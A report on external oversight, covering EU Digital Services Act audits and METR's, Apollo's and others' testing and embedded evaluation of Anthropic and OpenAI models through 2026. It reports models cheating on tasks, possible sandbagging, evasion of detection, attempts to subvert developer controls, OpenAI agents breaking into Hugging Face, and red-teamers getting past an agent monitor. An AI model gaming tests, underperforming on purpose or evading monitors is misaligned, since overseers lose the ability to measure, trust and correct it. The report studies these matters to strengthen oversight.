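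The Commission's detailed rules for this system took effect on 29 October 2025. They standardise how regulators and platforms handle requests, provide for secure places to analyse data, and require platforms to publish information that helps researchers apply. It is unclear how many requests have succeeded since then. The audits published in 2025 do not include this information because they covered a period before researchers could use the system.

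Platforms and researchers are likely to dispute what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the Act nor the detailed rules define "data", and argues that platforms narrow it to anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. Totals would be little use to a researcher studying how moderators treat a particular community, who might need to read individual posts and decisions.

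A separate rule, Article 40(12), covers data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers do not need a regulator's approval, and non-profits qualify as well as universities, which should help groups such as AlgorithmWatch. But researchers apply to the platform, so the company makes the first decision on whether to give its own critics access. The right matters more because older routes to platform data have closed. X withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut its research tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

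### The Commission acts against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmark misled users and that its public archive of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the third breach was that X stopped researchers from collecting public data independently and obstructed those who applied for access. The Commission gave X 90 working days to deal with the problems with the advertisement archive and researchers' access.

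X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in early 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, so researchers waited two years for a decision and may wait longer for a final one.

X's two auditors had examined, or declined to examine, the same three subjects.

| Subject | FTI, August 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
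|---|---|---|---|
| Design that misleads users | Too few controls to prevent it | No opinion | Breach |
| Archive of advertisements | Complied, but hard to search | No opinion | Breach |
| Researchers' access to public data | Complied | No opinion | Breach |

FTI was the toughest auditor of the first round, but it still passed X on two of the three duties about six weeks after the Commission announced, on 12 July 2024, its preliminary view that X was breaking all three. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* reports that FTI judged researchers' access by X's internal processes. The Commission considered whether researchers could actually get the data. A company can have a sound written procedure and still turn most applicants away, so an auditor testing this duty should talk to the applicants.

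Meta and TikTok face similar accusations. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that both made it too hard for researchers to get public data. It has not fined either company under the Act. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts all fines so far at €870 million, which is the sum of the penalties against X, AliExpress and Temu. In the audits published in 2025, no auditor gave a negative opinion on any duty in Article 40. For about a quarter of the services, auditors gave no opinion on access to public data.

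### Whether the Commission offsets the platforms' control

The Act does the most to reduce a platform's control over publication. HireVue could restrict the sharing of its audit, but X had to publish FTI's criticisms and give its reasons for rejecting them. If X had cut too much from the public version, the Commission would still have had the full text. Regulators use these documents. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national authorities spent a year going through the first reports to identify the most common risks.

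The Commission has done much less to offset the platforms' power to choose and pay their auditors. Its decision against X came from its own investigation and would probably have been much the same if X had never hired an auditor. Its investigations have even led many auditors to report less, because they stop judging whether a platform meets a duty once the Commission starts investigating the same question. Albert wrote in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts this practice.

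The Commission could adopt the Gujarat trial's repeat checks without changing the law. It receives the full reports and can demand data from the platforms, so it could recheck a sample of the auditors' opinions each year and publish the differences. The New York State Comptroller's staff did something similar with the city's hiring audits. Rechecking would make leniency visible and give cautious auditors a reason to test more, although a platform could still hire a lenient firm.

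Changing who appoints the auditor would require amending Article 37. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week public consultation on how well the Act has worked and what should change, including what role outside groups should have in enforcing it.

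## Outside testing of AI models by invitation, 2023 to mid-2026

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must have an auditor but can choose which one. Developers of the most capable AI models had more freedom between 2023 and mid-2026. Outsiders generally tested these models before release at the developer's invitation, and the developer decided when they could start, what they could use and how long they had.

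OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to probe GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. One team came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later became a separate non-profit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI. The team had early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and it could not test whether a little extra training would bring out dangerous abilities. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to make its findings public, and was not formally expected to influence the release.

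Other testers followed, including Apollo Research, SecureBio, the British government's UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

METR relied largely on invitations from developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone could download and test without the developers' permission.

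### How long testers had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers have made public. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it.

| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week for most of the work |
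| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Of the tests in the table, only METR's work on GPT-5 came close to that. These tests may not be typical, because many developers never disclosed how long testers had. Some of the testers OpenAI recruited for GPT-4o seem to have had about two and a half months before launch.

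A tester who gets too little time can decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second version two days later. It expected developing the necessary experiments to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the document it published with the model, but went ahead with the launch.

### What testers could see

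What testers can learn also depends on what the developer lets them see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access. Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to its users, perhaps by answering differently when they say they are conservative or liberal.

| Access | What the tester gets | A question the tester can now answer |
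|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the tester's prompts | Did the model pander in the conversations we tried? |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations, and the ability to retrain it | Does the model register the user's politics internally at all? |
| Outside-the-box | Company documents, code, training data and internal test results | Did the company find the pandering before release, and what did it do about it? |

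A tester with black-box access could run 10,000 conversations without seeing any pandering and still miss the prompt that triggers it. A developer that knows the test questions could also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. A tester with white-box access can check whether a simple program can work out the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't, the model is much less likely to pander in untested conversations. But neither method would show what the company knew. The tester needs company records to learn that, so the records are especially important for holding the company to account.

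Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside testers of leading models had been given only black-box access and limited documents. Some companies had argued that this was enough. While lobbying over the EU's AI law in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access, but the pandering example does not depend on their word.

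*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a better case for black-box testing, arguing that auditors should always have at least this access because it lets them observe how the actual system behaves, and that it carries fewer risks than stronger forms. Gender Shades needed only black-box access to measure the companies' errors. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum access can still be too little for some questions. An auditor can learn a lot about how often a model gives dangerous advice from its answers, but needs more access to find out whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

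### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to know whether this model, or others OpenAI might develop over the next six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep themselves running without humans. It published a dated account of the work.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR received an early version of the model |
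| 5 November | METR got access to the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 November | METR received a second version |
| 10 November | OpenAI answered the most critical questions |
| 11 November | METR learned that the second version was final |
| 12 November | METR learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 November | METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report |
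| 19 November | METR published its report |

So METR had only two days between learning of the bug and sending OpenAI its preliminary report. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person about 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. Based on the recent pace of progress, METR judged that this task length would probably stay below 20 hours for OpenAI's models over the next six months, which it considered too low to pose either danger.

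That judgement depended partly on what OpenAI told METR. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, had not directly pressured the model during training to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them. It also relied on confidential information from OpenAI to justify the 20-hour limit, so readers could not fully check that either. This was a weak form of outside-the-box access, because METR mainly had OpenAI's assurances instead of the records behind them.

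METR acknowledged that it could not rule out a sudden jump in ability from a scientific breakthrough or a large increase in computing power. It also had no good way to rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed, although it found no sign of this in 81 records of the model's reasoning. It did not assess whether people could misuse the model, for example to build weapons. It also mostly did not address whether the model might sabotage OpenAI's own work, partly because a convincing answer might need much deeper cooperation from the developer.

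METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

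Checking a report for trade secrets passes the proportionality test, but a right to block its conclusions fails because OpenAI could remove the secrets and leave the conclusions in place. Pymetrics accepted narrower terms in 2020, when its contract gave Northeastern University the final say over the text. METR had only an informal understanding with OpenAI, which the company could have abandoned if a finding became inconvenient.

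After METR's earlier report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed in an online discussion the cuts that resulted from OpenAI's review. He wrote that they consisted of details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent the company. He added that none of them affected METR's conclusions. The cuts seem minor, but readers who wanted to know how far METR could trust OpenAI's assurances would have wanted to see the details.

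When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it somewhat more: the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI kept the same right of approval. The model cheated on so many tasks that METR could not measure its ability reliably. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

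METR still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of existing ones, based on OpenAI's own test scores and the general trend in AI progress. Because its main test had failed, METR had to rely more on information from the company. It also warned that conventional pre-release testing could not establish whether future models were simply getting better at evading detection, because an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

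### The Frontier Risk Report

Pre-release tests also start late. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and an agent that can work without supervision could do harm in that time. METR proposed in its *Progress Report* (2025) to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

METR published the first of these, the Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and all four let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this evidence included how the companies used AI agents internally, and companies also told METR privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved. Anthropic went further and let a METR researcher work inside the company for several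 weeks with access to internal systems.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small operation without permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Because it had seen more than before, it could say this with fewer caveats.

The companies kept considerable control over publication. METR gave each one a private report on itself, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to METR's announcement in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Companies could also leave the project without public notice. These terms probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, but they make a reassuring report harder to interpret. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results were bad, the report would have named the same four companies and made the industry look better than it was. Hiring companies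 benefit in the same way when they withhold bad audits.

METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies had affected its choices, but it did not always defer to them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed part of the report and, in a review published on 8 May 2026, found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey that METR considered too small and too crude, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

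METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published its review of the original version as well as an updated one, so readers could see its objections. This is good evidence that METR could criticise a partner in public, but weaker evidence of what would happen if it disagreed with a company about whether a model was safe, since that would harm the company much more.

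### Whether METR is an auditor

METR has always been reluctant to call itself an auditor. After its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and it described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. Its priority was to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use, which did not require it to be an auditor.

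METR's reports carry more public weight than this description suggests. Developers discuss its results in the documents they publish with new models. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, and its president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate in September 2026. METR describes its work more confidently to its supporters. Its 2026 progress report called the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous outside study so far of the catastrophic risks of developing AI. That may well be true, since there were few comparable studies, but a reader could easily mistake the Frontier Risk Report for the kind of oversight METR had said it did not provide.

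METR's reports on OpenAI's models open with a note disclosing the company's right of approval, and a footnote explains what OpenAI could have blocked. But people who hear only that METR found a model to be low-risk will not see these disclosures. ORCAA's caveats about HireVue had the same problem.

Demand for such evaluators has grown since. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) describes a race to become the trusted outside evaluators of AI companies while the US government leaves the industry to police itself. Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

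### Money, free access and social ties

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from the companies it evaluates. Most of its income comes from donations, and it refuses any that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. A small part comes from its contract with the European AI Office.

METR does not seem to be short of money. In late 2025, it said it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work. By August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR can financially afford to lose a developer's goodwill, but it would still lose access to that developer's unreleased models.

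Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes a different view of payment, arguing that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in established industries. That would let more groups do the work, including those without generous donors. The Gujarat trial offers some support for both positions, since its auditors were well paid, but not by the plants they audited.

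METR does accept free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using their models. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR made 385 attempts on its two main sets of tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of about 12 billion tokens. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an evaluator that takes free tokens is not financially independent, because tokens are the main product these companies sell.

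The objection is only partly convincing. Nobody can test a model without using it, and developers could discourage thorough tests by charging METR for them. But METR also uses the tokens for its other research and for engineering, a benefit that is unrelated to the test and that a company could withdraw.

Gyges also traces an indirect financial link between METR and Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

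Personal relationships are harder to regulate than money. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally have to step aside. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Curi notes that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended.

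METR staff write down any potential conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test and doubts that the field passes it, because people move freely between AI companies, the evaluators and the charities that fund them. He asks how the public would react if oil companies had such close ties to the groups that assessed them.

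AI companies and safety officials respond that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluating its models. The shortage of qualified people explains the ties but does not make them harmless. None of the critics shows that a friendship or a grant changed one of METR's findings, though outsiders would struggle to detect such an influence.

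METR's confidentiality rules add to that difficulty. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information. It also warns them not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because this can reveal what it does have. The rules protect the companies' secrets, which helps explain why they give METR access. But if a developer stopped inviting METR, the rules would also prevent METR's staff from simply telling a journalist, and the public might learn of it only when no report appeared.

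## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Until then, METR and similar groups had mostly tested one model at a time, by invitation and shortly before its release.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he also proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, and promised that Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors.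 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Anthropic describes the Accord, companies pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much looser than a promise of ongoing, employee-like access. A developer might keep it by giving an evaluator a week with a finished model.

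The argument for working inside is that a test of the finished model comes too late and covers too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) repeats METR's point that a model can do harm inside the company before release, and notes that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The paper also argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research stood to gain from the argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But in June METR had given a similar warning about pre-release testing.

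### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, and can see about as much through its internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

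Anthropic can require redactions only in categories of sensitive information that it fixed in advance. But it also decides whether a particular item belongs in one of those categories, so how much it can redact depends partly on its own judgement. These terms are still clearly better than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI in 2025, which let OpenAI block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

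Anthropic shows evaluators some information that it will not show the public. It says some of this information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

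Until then, METR had worked under more restrictive terms. On 20 October it published a short review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report on the danger that models might act against their developer's wishes in high-stakes settings. METR had agreed to the review before the new arrangement, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not alter their conclusions.

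That review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so the review probably contained little the company would want to hide. Two weeks later METR published a much more ambitious study. METR had seen far more for this study, and Anthropic removed a great deal from it.

### Eleven weeks of evidence on Anthropic's research

In the new study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. AI systems that help build their successors could shorten the time between generations, leaving outsiders less time to notice and respond to dangers. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

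The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting before both the September pledge and the October terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work on a single question, whereas METR previously had a week or two to test a whole model. As in its earlier work, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

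METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal figures on computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw measurements from model training, test scores for unreleased Anthropic models, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but still gave METR more access than it expected. METR read the company's records but did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. Earlier evaluators had usually been able to question a model but not to read company records.

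Anthropic also narrowed the scope of the assessment. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding it had already seen, though it did know its own figures. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators partly so that someone could verify whether companies kept their safety commitments, and such a person would want to know how a company divides its computing power.

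### About twice as fast, with wide uncertainty

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to tasks where success is clearly defined and can be graded. METR was much less sure how far the improvement carried over to open-ended work.

Part of the evidence came from a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI designed the original, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic maintains its own version. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

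| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this figure because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa notes that METR found most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

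METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated how good its older models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, which makes recent progress harder to measure. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

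METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. On the simplest reading of the 80% estimate, if the rate has doubled, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, the average answer was that the best internal model made staff about 12 times faster at their own work.

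METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Even an accurate answer would not imply that progress was 12 times as fast. If an experiment takes five days to set up and five days to run on computers, AI that makes the setup 12 times faster cuts the total from ten days to about 5.4, so the whole experiment is less than twice as fast.

AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This fairly reports the central estimate, but leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the possibility that the true figure could be 1.3.

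### What Anthropic removed

METR opened its report by explaining the redactions. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

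METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could publish the benchmark trends, including scores for unreleased models, along with what some staff had said and its own estimate of AI's contribution. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it had to leave out included:

- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much better methods improve a model without extra computing power
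- details of bottlenecks, such as anything that might stop research from speeding up further
- details of forecasts.

Readers therefore know more about how fast Anthropic has been moving than about why, or how long it can continue. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This may be the most alarming statement in the assessment, but readers can hardly check it or see which obstacles METR considered, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

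According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld details to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine.

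Anthropic's reason for removing the material is serious. A company that has found a better way to train models has an ordinary commercial interest in keeping it secret, and if Amodei is right that the industry should slow down, publishing the method could also make everyone less safe. But the removal passes the proportionality test only if Anthropic also took out no more than this interest required, and the public cannot tell without seeing what is missing. METR has seen it, but recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

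Anthropic could have let METR give the rough size and direction of each redacted measure. Competitors would have learned little about method, and readers would have seen which evidence pointed towards faster progress. This would not always have worked, since METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to protect.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that a trusted evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for published evidence. She considered talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies premature, because companies do not make standard safety claims that someone can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In her view, researchers cannot develop safety standards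 if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see.

The November assessment fits her argument well. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. The METR team was not unanimous. Evidence that experts interpret differently is much more useful when other experts can see it, whereas readers could reasonably take an honest inspector's word for something like a pollution reading.

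### Two versions of the same statement

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

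The public sentence was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it presented a guess close to the threshold as a plain statement that the company was below it. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the danger that AI might dramatically speed up AI research. In its companion review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra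 thought in November that Anthropic had crossed it.

An outsider with only the public report could not have found this discrepancy. METR could also tell the public about it, unlike Engler, who had read ORCAA's caveats about HireVue but had promised not to share them. METR had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, in May, but the new criticism was more pointed because it concerned whether Anthropic had described its own evidence fairly.

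### Who else could read the full report

Redaction would matter less if somebody with power over Anthropic could read the unredacted text. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may cut confidential material from the public version of an audit, but the European Commission still receives the full text. METR's assessment was voluntary, and no such rule applied to it.

Politicians and commentators have looked for other ways to see the missing evidence. On 27 November a UK parliamentary committee wrote to ask for the unredacted report. No reply appears to have been published by early December. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supported her and added that Congress should ask for everything else Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject.

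A legislative committee could read the report in confidence, so Anthropic's wish to keep its methods from competitors is a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee than from the public. A committee would also be a forum in Bovens's sense, because it could question the company's executives and judge their answers. But Anthropic is an American company, so it could probably refuse a request from the UK Parliament far more easily than a subpoena from Congress.

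### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It divided the work among four organisations. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, which builds tools for analysing how AI systems behave, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
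|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and probably its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site, with findings for OpenAI and the public |
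| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

All four may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its protocols also cover settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". In other professions, that term usually means a wait before someone who has left an inspector can work for a company it inspects, or the reverse.

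Apollo Research will examine four claims about subversion, meaning models' covert attempts to get around OpenAI's controls: that OpenAI's training did not reward it, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally, and that their written reasoning would reveal it if they did. For the first part of the work, OpenAI will provide unreleased models, versions saved at different points in training, training data, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. This is far more than outside testers could see in 2023, and it lets Apollo Research look for the origin of a fault, which it could not do with only a finished model.

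METR will examine one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI chose the run, which is its largest so far. METR will decide what to look for, including problems that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. In November, METR and OpenAI still had only a preliminary agreement for the second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

It would follow an earlier exercise that seems to have led to repairs. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A second assessment could check the repairs, as the Gender Shades retest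 checked the companies' new versions.

According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will judge the scope and quality of the tests that OpenAI applies to its models late in their development. This is narrower than judging the models, but it could be valuable because OpenAI's public statements about a model's behaviour depend on tests like these.

Goodfire's work is the hardest to call an audit. OpenAI says the work is mainly for monitoring and debugging training, and that its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI still chose a company it had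 considered buying to be one of its outside assessors.

### When OpenAI has to confirm what its staff said

An unusual rule in Apollo Research's agreement bars it from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

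Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. If Apollo can find the gap in the system's logs, it can report the gap even if OpenAI objects. If it can't, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo could report that the company declined to attest to something relevant, but not what the engineer said.

The rule has some merit. One employee may be mistaken or may know only some of the facts. A formal statement also commits the company more than an informal conversation does. If the statement appeared in a public report and turned out to be wrong, it would be easier to hold against OpenAI than the private assurances METR relied on in 2025.

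But the rule most restricts the evidence that an embedded evaluator is best placed to get. Someone who works in the building for four months will hear about problems that nobody wrote down, and OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the most embarrassing ones. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included remarks by individual researchers. Under Apollo Research's rule, each remark would have needed the company's confirmation or separate proof.

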